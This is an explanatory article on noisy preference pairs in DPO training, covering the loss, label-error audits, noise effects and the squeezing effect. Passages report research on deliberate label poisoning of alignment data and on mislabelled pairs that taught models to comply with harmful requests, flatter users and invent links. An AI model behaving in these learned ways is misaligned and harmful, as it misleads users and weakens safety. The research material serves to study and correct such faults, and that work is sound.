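# Noisy and uninformative preference pairs in DPO, and methods that weight each pair

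## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and its gradient

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Training makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers first train a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then use reinforcement learning to steer the language model towards responses with a high predicted reward. DPO skips both steps and trains the language model directly on the pairs. It usually follows pretraining on a large body of text and supervised fine-tuning on example answers. DPO is still in use, and the reports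 on three model families, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), *Jais 2* (2026) and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), describe a DPO stage.

Standard DPO treats every label as correct and every pair as worth learning from. Neither assumption holds in real datasets. Annotators make mistakes, AI judges have biases, many pairs contain two responses of similar quality, and some correctly labeled pairs teach the model nothing new. Some proposed remedies correct for a single error rate across the whole dataset. Others weight each pair separately, flip labels that look wrong, or reduce how strongly training lowers the probability of rejected responses. The practical question is whether any of these methods beats plain DPO with carefully chosen settings.

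### Who or what labels the pairs

The older datasets rely on crowdworkers. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), the Anthropic paper behind the HH-RLHF dataset, describes workers who chatted with a model, saw two candidate responses at each turn and picked the more helpful and honest one. (For a separate red-teaming dataset, they picked the more harmful one.) The interface also recorded how strong each preference was, but Anthropic used this only to drop the weakest preferences. It treated the rest as binary and weighted them equally, with no ties. Anthropic did not select workers on the quality of their labels, and in a later check its own researchers agreed with them only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

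Later human datasets were collected more carefully. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected three to five independent judgements per pair, using specialist annotators for science, code and languages other than English. Annotators chose which response was better and by how much, from "slightly better" to "much better". The team kept the three judgements that agreed most, discarded the pair if these still differed widely, and otherwise averaged them. The released dataset of about 40,000 pairs includes some with an average of exactly zero, but the team excluded these when training reward models.

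Much preference data now comes from AI judges. Wang and colleagues note that the popular UltraFeedback dataset was annotated by GPT-4, which scores 86% on RewardBench, a test of picking the better response, and tends to favour its own answers. In the 2026 pipeline for *Apertus 1.5*, 24 models of very different sizes answered each prompt, and a large Qwen3 model rated every answer from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. The top-rated answer became the chosen response and the bottom-rated one the rejected response, which yielded 245,898 pairs. The Jais 2 team also used a frontier model to judge responses for its set of more than 200,000 pairs.

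Some preference labels come from a fixed rule instead of a judge. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), about half of the DPO data for the Olmo 3 models is labelled this way. In these 125,000 pairs, the chosen answer always comes from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter model. *Olmo 3* (2025) reasons that the gap in quality between the two responses matters more than the quality of either. The rule will be right most of the time, but nobody checks for pairs in which the small model gave the better answer. For code and mathematics, more reliable labels are possible. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built pairs in which the chosen program had passed verification by execution and the rejected one had failed at least one unit test, so the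 labels are about as reliable as the tests.

Each DPO training example consists of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The example looks the same whether a panel preferred the chosen response unanimously or by a bare majority, and whether a judge scored the two responses 4.8 and 1.2 or 4.1 and 4.0. The standard loss has no term for these differences in preference strength.

### From a comparison to a loss

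To learn from comparisons, DPO needs a model of how they come about. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Each response y to a prompt has a hidden reward r(y), and the probability that a labeller prefers response A to response B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has a 95% chance. Even in this idealised model, labels can therefore favour the response with the lower reward, though rarely when the gap is large.

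In RLHF the reward comes from a separate model. Rafailov and colleagues found that the language model could supply it. Their argument starts from the usual aim of RLHF, which is to find a policy π (the model in training) that earns high reward without straying far from a reference model π_ref. The reference model is a frozen copy, normally the model as it stood before preference training. A number β, beta, sets the price of straying. For any reward function the best policy has a known form:

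π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a sum over every possible response, which makes the probabilities add up to one. No one can compute it in practice. But the equation also runs backwards, from policy to reward:

r(y) = β × [log π(y) − log π_ref(y)] + β log Z

Z depends on the prompt and is the same for both responses, so it cancels once Bradley-Terry takes the difference between two rewards. What is left is the margin, m:

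m = β × [gain(chosen) − gain(rejected)], where gain(y) = log π(y) − log π_ref(y)

The gain is the amount by which the response's log-likelihood has risen since preference training began. A positive margin means that the policy has moved in the direction of the label, and a negative one that it has moved the other way. The DPO loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that Bradley-Terry assigns to the observed label:

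L = −log σ(m)

The size of a margin is hard to interpret without its β. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. The Jais 2 team settled on 0.1 after a search, and the LLM-jp-4 team used 0.5. At β = 0.1, a margin of 3 requires the two gains to differ by 30, so the odds between the two responses have shifted by a factor of e^30. The Apertus team set β to 25 for the offline DPO of its 70-billion-parameter model, but it also divided each log-likelihood by the length of the response. For two responses of 250 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), this is equivalent to a β of 0.1 on the undivided sum. A rule such as "distrust pairs whose margin is below −2" therefore does not carry over from one training set-up to another.

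### The gradient and the pair coefficient

Training lowers the loss by small steps against its gradient, and two lines of calculus are enough to find it. The derivative of −log σ(m) with respect to m is −σ(−m). The reference model is frozen, so only the policy's two log-likelihoods contribute to the gradient of m. Together:

∇L = −β σ(−m) × [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

A training step moves against the gradient and has two parts. One raises the likelihood of the chosen response, and the other, called the negative gradient, lowers the likelihood of the rejected response. Both are scaled by β σ(−m). Since β is the same for every pair, the scaling differs between pairs only through σ(−m), which is called the pair coefficient.

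| Margin m | Policy and label | Probability of the label, σ(m) | Loss | Pair coefficient, σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | strong agreement | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | no evidence either way | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −2 | contradiction | 0.12 | 2.13 | 0.88 |

DPO therefore already weights its pairs, and it gives the most weight to those the policy ranks opposite to the label. A pair with m = −2 gets roughly eighteen times the coefficient of a pair with m = 3. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) maps m to a scale from −1 to 1 using tanh(m/2), where a value near −1 means that the model confidently ranks the pair opposite to its label.

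At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so every margin is zero and every pair has a coefficient of 0.50. All later differences in the coefficient come from what the policy has learned since, including from bad labels.

The coefficient also shrinks as a pair's margin grows, which reduces that pair's effect on the update. Rafailov and colleagues tried a baseline that raises the log-likelihood of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones without this coefficient. The resulting model, asked to summarise Reddit posts, repeated the word "when" over and over. They attributed this to the unconstrained lowering of likelihoods.

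### What the loss leaves open

The margin depends only on the difference between the two log-likelihoods, not on their levels. Suppose β is 0.1 and the reference model gives both responses a log-likelihood of −100. If training moves the chosen response to −95 and the rejected one to −125, the gains are +5 and −25 and the margin is 3. If it moves them to −120 and −150, the gains are −20 and −50, and the margin is again 3. The loss is the same in both cases, although in the second the chosen response is hundreds of millions of times less likely than under the reference model.

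*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) maps the loss when the reference model gives the chosen response a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1. The loss is lowest where the rejected response's probability approaches zero, regardless of the chosen response's probability. In real training runs, the chosen response often becomes less likely while the margin grows, an effect known as likelihood displacement.

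This freedom comes from the Bradley-Terry model. Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves all the preference probabilities unchanged. In theory the levels are still fixed, because the probabilities of all possible responses must sum to one. But a dataset with two responses per prompt does not constrain the other responses, so any probability those two lose can move to any of the others.

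The margin is also relative to the reference model, so it does not show which response the policy is more likely to produce. Suppose the reference model assigns log-probabilities of −140 to the chosen response and −100 to the rejected one, and training moves them to −120 and −110. The margin is then 3 and the loss is close to zero, but the policy is still about 22,000 times as likely to produce the rejected response as the chosen one. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) makes the general point that when the reference model favours the rejected response, a policy can reach a low loss and still favour that response.

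### Flipped, ambiguous and low-information pairs

Three kinds of preference pair cause problems for this loss. The prompt "Why is it colder in winter?" can illustrate all three. The right answer is that the Earth's axis tilts one hemisphere away from the Sun, and a common wrong answer is that the Earth is further from the Sun in winter.

A **label flip** is a pair whose chosen and rejected responses are swapped relative to the true preference. Here, the chosen response would give the distance explanation and the rejected one the tilt explanation, perhaps because the annotator shared the misconception. The noise rate is the probability of a flip, either across a whole dataset or for a single pair. Experimenters usually create flips deliberately so that they know which pairs are flipped. In natural data, they have to use a proxy to identify them. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), for instance,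 removes pairs whose rejected response scores at least as high as the chosen one, so the filter's reliability depends on how accurate the scores are.

An **ambiguous pair** has two responses of about equal quality, or responses on which competent annotators disagree. For example, the chosen response might give the tilt explanation in one sentence, and the rejected one might give it in a full paragraph on day length and the angle of sunlight. Some readers prefer the sentence and others the paragraph, so there is no single correct label to restore. In the human study by Rafailov and colleagues, people agreed with each other 65% of the time when they compared summaries from two closely matched systems, and 87% of the time when one system was much worse.

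The policy learns little from a **low-information pair**, even though the pair's label is right. For example, the chosen response might give the tilt explanation while the rejected one is a string of random words that the policy had almost no chance of producing. Cai and colleagues tried something close to this on code, with gibberish of matched length as the rejected responses, and found that it added little beyond further training on the chosen responses alone. A pair can also carry little information because its responses are nearly the same text. Any tokens that they share from the start contribute equally to both halves of the gradient and cancel. A pair may also be too hard for the model to learn from, in which case the margin fails to grow and the coefficient stays high without any benefit. DPO's own weighting reduces the weight only of pairs that the policy has already separated.

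The categories overlap, and authors define them differently. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) sort pairs into clean, flipped and tied. Their "tied" category covers both pairs whose responses are similar in quality and pairs for which the margin gives too little evidence. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) uses "margin" to mean the gap between two quality scores rather than m. It reports worse results from training only on pairs with a narrow gap, but argues that these pairs are still informative if training handles them properly.

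A flipped pair and a hard but correct pair can have the same margin, which is the central difficulty for any method that uses the policy's own behaviour to assess pairs. If the rest of the data favours accurate answers, the tilt explanation gains likelihood, and the margin on the flipped pair about winter might fall to −2. With the right label, the same two responses might also have a margin of −2 if the rest of the data favours short, confident answers and the distance explanation gains more likelihood. DPO gives both pairs a coefficient of 0.88, which produces a needed correction on the hard pair but a strong push towards a false answer on the flipped one. A rule that cuts the weight of every pair at −2 suppresses both updates.

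Experiments suggest that the margin only partly separates mislabelled pairs from correctly labelled ones. Cho and colleagues swapped the labels on 20% of their pairs and computed a flip score for each pair from its margin. When one swapped and one untouched pair were chosen at random, the swapped pair had the higher score about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Some of the untouched pairs were probably already mislabelled, so the true figure may be somewhat higher.

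## How mislabelled pairs change what DPO learns

### How many labels are wrong

Real preference datasets have no ground truth, so auditors estimate how many pairs are mislabelled by comparing the labels with the judgements of new annotators, a set of reward models or a strong language model. The estimates vary a good deal depending on which of these they use.

HH-RLHF has had several audits. *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) scored the dataset's pairs with eight high-ranking reward models. None of the models agreed with the human label on 7% of pairs, and only one to three did on another 19%. In one pair where none agreed, a user asks what to buy a dog for Christmas. The chosen response suggests asking the dog, and the rejected one suggests a bed and some toys. Three annotators also relabelled a sample of 160 pairs. Where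 the annotators and all eight models disagreed with the original label, Yeh and colleagues attributed 64% of cases to plain mistakes. The rest involved subjective questions, differing standards, or two bad responses.

Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare each pair with a similar one from the same dataset and decide whether either label was wrong. It flagged about 15% of randomly drawn training pairs and 18% of randomly drawn test pairs. But AI judges are not very reliable at this task. When Song and colleagues gave the test pairs to two more models, all three agreed only 48% of the time.

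Researchers can also use a reward model to check the labels it was trained on. In *RLTHF* (2025), such a model contradicted 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a set of comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Flipping those labels before DPO raised the trained model's score from 51.0 to 55.7 on HH-RLHF, but only from 59.4 to 60.2 on TL;DR. *RLTHF* also used the flipped labels as ground truth, which may have favoured the model trained on them.

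*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher figure for HH-RLHF, 39%, using Cleanlab, a program that flags suspicious labels. But that is a percentage of 321,600 single responses instead of 160,800 pairs. A poor response can still be better than the one it is paired with, so a flag on one response does not show that the pair's label is reversed. The other estimates for HH-RLHF range from about 15% to 26%.

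Pan and colleagues flag only 6% of the responses in UltraFeedback, but other comparisons make its labels look less reliable. *UltraFeedback* (2023), the paper that introduced the dataset, compares GPT-4's judgments with those of three students on 400 pairs from four prompt collections. GPT-4 agreed with an individual student 60% of the time and with the majority 69% of the time. The students agreed with each other about as often as GPT-4 agreed with any one of them. They could also declare a tie, so guessing would have produced less than 50% agreement. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, the rankings of an independently trained reward model matched about 75% of UltraFeedback's orderings. Across the datasets in that study, dropping the pairs where the two differed improved DPO results on almost all benchmarks.

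Disagreement between annotators is a poor measure of error. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied MultiPref, a dataset in which four people judged each of 10,000 pairs. The annotators diverged on 39% of the pairs, even excluding those on which nobody had more than a slight preference. Their weighted kappa was 0.27, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Among the disagreements the researchers examined by hand, errors in a response played a part in only 14%, against 38% for length and 20% for unclear prompts. Most of the disagreement is a matter of taste, so 39% is not an estimate of how many labels are flipped.

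An average error rate also does not show which pairs are wrong. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (June 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues searched Dolci, the preference dataset behind the Olmo 3 models, for patterns of faulty pairs. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into features that often match recognisable concepts. They grouped related features and looked for groups that were more active on chosen responses than on rejected ones. These differences predicted how the model's answers would change after DPO, with an R² of 0.9 for patterns across the whole dataset and 0.58 for patterns specific to one kind of prompt.

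In a number of pairs, the chosen response complied with an unsafe request and the rejected response refused. In a test of four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the largest trained on a different dataset), the models refused fewer harmful requests after DPO than before. Ai2 (2026), the institute that publishes Dolci, attributes part of the drop to such pairs. In much of Dolci, the 32-billion-parameter model's answer is always labelled as chosen over the small model's. This rule would create such a pair whenever the large model complied with an unsafe request and the small one refused.

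Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, a plainer account of the same work, lists other faults among the roughly 260,000 pairs. Some pairs taught the model to praise users for nonsensical physics. Others taught it to supply links on sensitive topics, and nearly all of those links were invented. One cluster rewarded vivid fan fiction about characters whose flatulence kills the fish in a pond. These faults are narrow and repetitive rather than random, which strongly affects what DPO learns.

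### What random flips do to the target margin

Random slips are the easier case to analyse. Suppose that competent people prefer response A to response B with probability η (eta), and that every label then has the same chance ε (epsilon) of being flipped. The probability that a recorded label favours A is

q = (1 − ε)η + ε(1 − η)

Let m be the margin in favour of A. Over many labels of this pair, the average DPO loss is −q log σ(m) − (1 − q) log σ(−m), and its derivative is σ(m) − q. The loss is therefore lowest where σ(m) equals q, at a margin of

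m* = logit(q) = log(q / (1 − q))

With clean labels, the target would be logit(η). If η is 0.9 and a fifth of labels are flipped, q is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the target falls from 2.20 to 1.05. At β = 0.1, the two responses' gains in log-likelihood should then differ by about 10.5 instead of 22.

| True preference, η | Target with no flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips | 40% flips |
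|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.52 | 1.05 | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.35 | 0.83 | 0.40 |

Flipped labels shrink the target most for clear preferences. With 10% flips, the target drops by more than half for a near-unanimous preference (0.99) and by about a fifth for a mild one (0.60). No target can exceed logit(1 − ε), which is 2.20 at 10% flips and 1.39 at 20%. At 40%, near-unanimous and strong preferences have almost the same target, so the labels carry little information about how much better the chosen response is.

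But none of the targets in the table changes sign. Rearranging the formula for q shows why:

q − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(η − ½)

If every label has the same chance ε of being flipped, and ε is below one half, the observed preference probability q stays on the same side of one half as the true probability η. Uniform flips therefore weaken the preferences DPO learns, but with unlimited data they never make it prefer the worse response. Loss corrections that assume a single noise rate try to undo this weakening. Noise does lasting damage only if the data is limited, the policy memorises individual errors, or the flip rate differs between pairs.

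### Limited data and memorised errors

The factor (1 − 2ε) also determines how much data the policy needs. Each flip cancels a correct label, so the average signal shrinks by that factor while the scatter in the labels stays about the same. Detecting a mild preference with the same confidence then takes roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels, which is 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are flipped, 25 times at 40%, and 100 times at 45%.

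Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO on summarisation and dialogue. The model generated the responses, and a larger reward model supplied the "true" preferences. The team corrupted these preferences at rates from 5% to 50%, then used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's responses beat those of the model before DPO. Below 30% noise, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half of its comparisons at 45% noise, and training made it worse only at 50%, where the labels were random.

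Raising β did not protect the model in these tests, and more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) hurt it. Removing low-confidence pairs helped against some types of noise. The exact numbers come from a small 2024 model and should not be applied to current models, but the shape of the curve is more likely to carry over because it follows from the arithmetic of weak signals.

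The policy can also memorise wrong labels. The target logit(q) applies when the same pair has many labels, but a DPO dataset usually has only one label per pair. With a single label, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin grows in the direction of the label, even if the label is wrong. Correctly labelled pairs on related prompts limit how far the policy fits a flipped pair, but a policy with enough capacity and enough passes over the data can still learn the flipped pair as an exception.

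DPO's weighting adds to the pressure to fit mislabelled pairs. Suppose that 10% of labels are flipped and that the policy favours the truly better response by a margin of 3 on every pair. A correctly labelled pair then has a coefficient of 0.047, while a flipped pair has a margin of −3 and a coefficient of 0.953. Averaged over the dataset, the correct pairs contribute 0.9 × 0.047 = 0.043 and the flipped pairs 0.1 × 0.953 = 0.095, so the flipped pairs supply about 69% of the total coefficient.

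| Margin in favour of the truly better response | Share of total coefficient from flipped pairs, at 10% flips |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 2.20 | 50% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 4 | 86% |

The share reaches one half at a margin of 2.20, which is logit(0.9), the highest target that 10% flips allow. If the policy had to treat all pairs alike, the pushes from correct and flipped pairs would balance there and the margin would stop growing. Real policies can go further because they also pick up details of individual pairs. Once they have fitted the correct pairs well, most of what remains to be learned is errors. (The coefficient is only part of a pair's influence, since the log-likelihood gradients it multiplies also differ in size and direction.)

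Song and colleagues tracked the loss during one pass of DPO over HH-RLHF with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, comparing pairs that their AI judge had confirmed as faulty with clean pairs. At step 100 the two groups had nearly the same loss. By step 1,200 the average loss had risen to 0.955 on the faulty pairs and fallen to 0.543 on the clean ones. The policy agreed with the label on 41% of the faulty pairs and 71% of the clean ones. After one pass, it had come to favour the response that the label rejected in most of the faulty pairs, so it had not memorised the errors.

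A pair with a loss of 0.955 has a coefficient of about 0.62, and one with a loss of 0.543 has a coefficient of about 0.42. If 15% of the dataset were faulty pairs with the higher coefficient and the rest had the lower one, the faulty pairs would contribute about a fifth of the total coefficient. That is more than their share of the data but far below 69%, because the margins in this run stayed small. Longer training or a cleaner separation of the correct pairs would raise this share.

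A high loss could also mean that a pair is correct but hard. To test this, Song and colleagues compared each pair's gradient at step 100 with the change that training made to the model over the next 500 steps. That change opposed the updates from 57% of the faulty pairs and 37% of the clean ones, although the losses had not yet diverged. It also opposed those from 45% of the pairs that the search had flagged but the judge had cleared. The faulty pairs therefore tended to conflict with the rest of the data, though the groups overlap considerably.

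Repairing the labels helped a little. Song and colleagues flipped the labels on 2,890 training pairs, deleted another 974 pairs, and retrained from scratch. Accuracy rose from 68.5% to 69.0% on the original test pairs and from 69.2% to 69.8% on a test set with corrected labels, with one training run per version. These gains don't show the full effect of noise in HH-RLHF, because most of the suspected errors remained. The repairs affected 2.4% of the training pairs, whereas the same judge faulted about 15% of pairs drawn at random.

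### Errors that favour one kind of response

So far every label has had the same chance of being flipped, which is **uniform noise**. Under **one-sided noise**, labels are flipped in one direction only. Suppose people truly prefer a short answer to a long one 60% of the time, but a labeller impressed by length reverses a fifth of the short answer's wins and none of its losses. The short answer then wins only 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the recorded labels. Its target margin falls from 0.41 to −0.08, so DPO learns to prefer the long answer. Only 12% of the labels are wrong, and the same number of uniform flips would have left the target at 0.31.

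One-sided flips can also exaggerate a true preference. If the labeller reversed a fifth of the long answer's wins instead, the short answer's target would rise to 0.75. Strong preferences are harder to overturn. At η = 0.9, the labeller would have to reverse more than 44% of the better response's wins.

**Pair-dependent noise** is the general case, in which each pair has its own flip rate. People make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, and *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) simulates this by flipping labels more often where a reward model gives the two responses similar scores. This kind of noise is fairly harmless if the flip rate stays below one half for every pair, because each target then keeps its sign and shrinks most for pairs where the choice matters least.

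When the flip rate for some recognisable kind of pair exceeds one half, DPO learns the reverse of the true preference on those pairs. If most annotators believed that winter is cold because the Earth is further from the Sun, collecting more labels from them would make the policy more certain of the wrong answer. Suppose that one pair in twenty belongs to such a kind, with a flip rate of 90%, and that all other labels are correct. The overall noise rate is only 4.5%, but for a true preference of 0.9 the target log-odds on the affected pairs move from 2.20 to −1.52. Pan and colleagues make the same point using the expected loss, which for each example mixes the loss on the right label with the loss on wrong ones, weighted by that example's own error rate.

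Gao and colleagues found that three types of noise (uniform flips, flips governed by the Bradley-Terry probabilities, and flips from random errors in the reward scores) did similar harm when applied at the same rate. They concluded that the harm depended on the rate of noise, not its type. But under all three, the better response remained more likely to win each comparison, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a labeller is reliably wrong about one kind of prompt.

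Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) describes such a case in the data for an earlier model, OLMo 2 7B. The model refused certain harmful requests before DPO, but afterwards it often complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers took 150 prompts that showed this change and recorded how the model's internal activity differed between the complying answer and the refusal. They ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference in activity between the chosen and rejected responses resembled the difference they had recorded. The pairs near the top included some whose chosen response complied with a harmful or explicit request and whose rejected response refused.

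Removing the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs and repeating DPO cut the rate of harmful responses by 63%. Keeping the pairs but swapping their labels cut it by 78% and slightly reduced mathematics performance. The researchers take the second result as a sign of systematic mislabelling, but it is weaker evidence than it seems, because swapping the labels creates thousands of new examples of refusal and would reduce compliance even if the original labels were defensible. Some of those labels arguably were defensible. In one of the top five pairs, the preferred response is a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and reasonable people differ on whether a model should write that. Removing the pairs adds no examples of refusal, so the removal result avoids this problem, and it links the behaviour to under a tenth of the data.

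The errors could also be traced to particular models. Twenty language models had generated the responses in the dataset, and leaving out the data from the worst four reduced the behaviour by 84%. Pairs at the bottom of the ranking taught the opposite behaviour, including one that rewards a refusal to write a sarcastic review of a children's television programme. The policy was therefore trained on contradictory labels for similar requests, and it learned to comply.

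Which labels are wrong can matter more than how many are wrong. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?* that flipping a small, deliberately selected share of labels harmed DPO more than flipping a larger share at random.

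## What happens when a model is pushed away from rejected responses

Every DPO update lowers the likelihood of a rejected response, even when the label is wrong. The lost probability moves to other responses, and much of it tends to go to whatever the model was already most likely to produce. Ren and Sutherland named this the squeezing effect. Ren (2025) traces it from a single update to full DPO training in the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*.

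### Where the probability goes

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, called a logit (z), and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i) / (sum of e^(z_j) over all tokens j)

Suppose a gradient step of size η lowers the log-likelihood of one output, r. The logits then change as follows:

- the logit of r falls by η(1 − p_r)
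- the logit of every other output i rises by η p_i

The most likely output therefore gets the largest increase. For example, suppose a model answers "Why is it colder in winter?" with one of four words. "Tilt" and "sunlight" are acceptable answers, and "distance" and "wind" are wrong. The table shows the results of single steps with η = 1, which are much larger than real training steps.

| Answer | Before | "Wind" pushed down | "Tilt" pushed down | "Wind" pushed down and "sunlight" pushed up |
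|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | 60.0% | 70.8% | 45.4% | 42.9% |
| Sunlight | 25.0% | 20.8% | 36.2% | 48.6% |
| Distance | 10.0% | 7.2% | 12.5% | 7.2% |
| Wind | 5.0% | 1.3% | 5.9% | 1.3% |

When the step pushes "wind" down, "wind" loses less than 4 percentage points but "tilt" gains almost 11. The other 7 points come from "sunlight" and "distance", neither of which was labeled as rejected. When the step instead pushes down "tilt", the most likely answer, all three alternatives gain.

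A little algebra gives the dividing line. For a small step, an output i other than r gains probability only if

p_i > (sum of all squared probabilities) − p_r

With "wind" as the rejected answer, the right-hand side is 0.435 − 0.05 = 0.385, and only "tilt" has a probability above that. With "tilt" as the rejected answer, the right-hand side is negative, so every other answer gains probability. The formula also fits two trends that Ren describes. Squeezing is worse when the model's probability is already concentrated on a few outputs, which raises the sum of squares, and when the rejected output is less likely, which lowers p_r. If "wind" had started at 0.1% and "distance" at 14.9%, the same step would have lowered "wind" by less than 0.1 percentage points and still raised "tilt" by about 9 points.

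The squeezing looks fairly harmless in this example, since "tilt" is right and the main harm is that a good alternative loses probability. But which answer gains probability depends only on what the model already favours. If "distance" had been the most likely answer, pushing down "wind" would have strengthened the misconception.

This process happens at every token of a full response. A 250-token response with a log-likelihood of −100 has a geometric mean probability of about 67% per token, so a response can be extremely unlikely as a whole and still consist mostly of tokens the model would have chosen itself. Lowering its likelihood makes the next-token distribution flatter at those tokens and more peaked at the few surprising ones.

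### Why the push continues at low probability

Lowering a rejected response's probability from 10% to 1% adds as much to the DPO margin as lowering it from 1% to 0.1%, even though the drop is 9 percentage points in the first case and 0.9 in the second. The margin can therefore keep growing as training lowers the probability of a response that the model would almost never produce.

Cho and colleagues argue in *Rethinking DPO* that the rejected response dominates training because the derivative of log p with respect to p is 1/p, which grows as p falls. If the chosen response has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the derivatives are 2.5 and 10. When the rejected response's probability falls to 0.01, its derivative rises to 100. They warn that updates become unbounded as the probability approaches zero.

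That warning is too strong for a model with a softmax, because training changes the logits, and the probabilities are computed from them. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Curse of Repulsion*, give 1 − p as the derivative of log p with respect to the output's own logit. For the same two responses, the derivative is 0.6 and 0.9. It never exceeds 1, so the push on an unlikely output is close to its maximum but does not grow without limit.

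A better argument that the rejected response dominates is that the chosen response has limited room to rise. A response with a probability of 0.4 can gain at most 0.92 in log-likelihood, because its probability cannot exceed 1. At β = 0.1, a margin of 3 requires the chosen response's gain to exceed the rejected response's by 30, so the rejected response's log-likelihood must fall by more than 29. Long responses have more room, since one that starts at a log-likelihood of −100 could in principle gain 100. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, a common step before DPO, uses up part of this room.

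DPO's pair coefficient eventually weakens the push, but it depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, not on how unlikely the rejected response is. A rejected response with a probability of one in a million starts with the same coefficient as any other. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, attributes squeezing to such "easy negatives" and argues that the coefficient is often too weak to suppress their gradient.

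### Why raising the chosen response does not cancel the effect

DPO raises one response while lowering the other, which removes the squeezing completely in the one-word example. The chosen word's logit rises by η, the rejected word's logit falls by η, and the other logits don't change. In the last column of the table, "tilt" and "distance" each lose 28% of their probability to "sunlight", and neither gains from the push against "wind".

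The two pushes cancel only when they act on the same softmax, which means that the preceding text must be the same. Ren gives the example of a chosen response that begins "I think" and a rejected one that begins "I don't believe". They share a context until the second word, where one has "think" and the other "don't". After that, the positive push acts on continuations of "I think" and the negative push on continuations of "I don't". The pushes still partly offset each other because the model uses the same parameters in both contexts, but they do so less as the texts diverge.

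Ren tested the effect of pushing a model away from rejected responses, using a very small model that had a vocabulary of 16 tokens and predicted each token from the one before. The chosen and rejected sequences were random and equally long. Training on the chosen sequences alone made the model's predictions flatter. Adding equally strong pushes against the rejected sequences made them more peaked. Since the data contained no pattern or preference to learn, the peaks must have come from the updates.

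For a real dataset, Ren separates the forces on a chosen response into three. Its own positive push is strong and local. The push against its paired response pulls it down somewhat, because the two share a prompt. The third force is the combined squeezing from the rejected responses to all the other prompts. Each contributes very little, but there are thousands of them, and the effect grows as training makes those responses less likely. This would explain likelihood displacement. (Pairs whose responses are very similar can cause displacement by another route.)

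To check this account, Ren tracked the likelihood of many kinds of response while training Pythia and Qwen1.5 models, with at most 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 pairs from HH-RLHF or UltraFeedback. During DPO, nearly all of them became less likely, including random word sequences absent from the training data. The one sequence that became more likely was built by taking the model's most probable token at each position of the chosen response, as the squeezing effect predicts. Some of the trained models also fell into loops, such as thanking the user again and again.

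In theory, squeezing is worst for unlikely responses, so making the rejected responses more likely before DPO should reduce it. Ren tried this by running supervised fine-tuning on both the chosen and the rejected responses, followed by ordinary DPO. Before DPO, this model was slightly worse than the usual one, winning 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude. The likelihoods of other responses also fell more slowly, as predicted. The extra fine-tuning data could account for some of the improvement, and the method is risky if the rejected responses contain harmful material.

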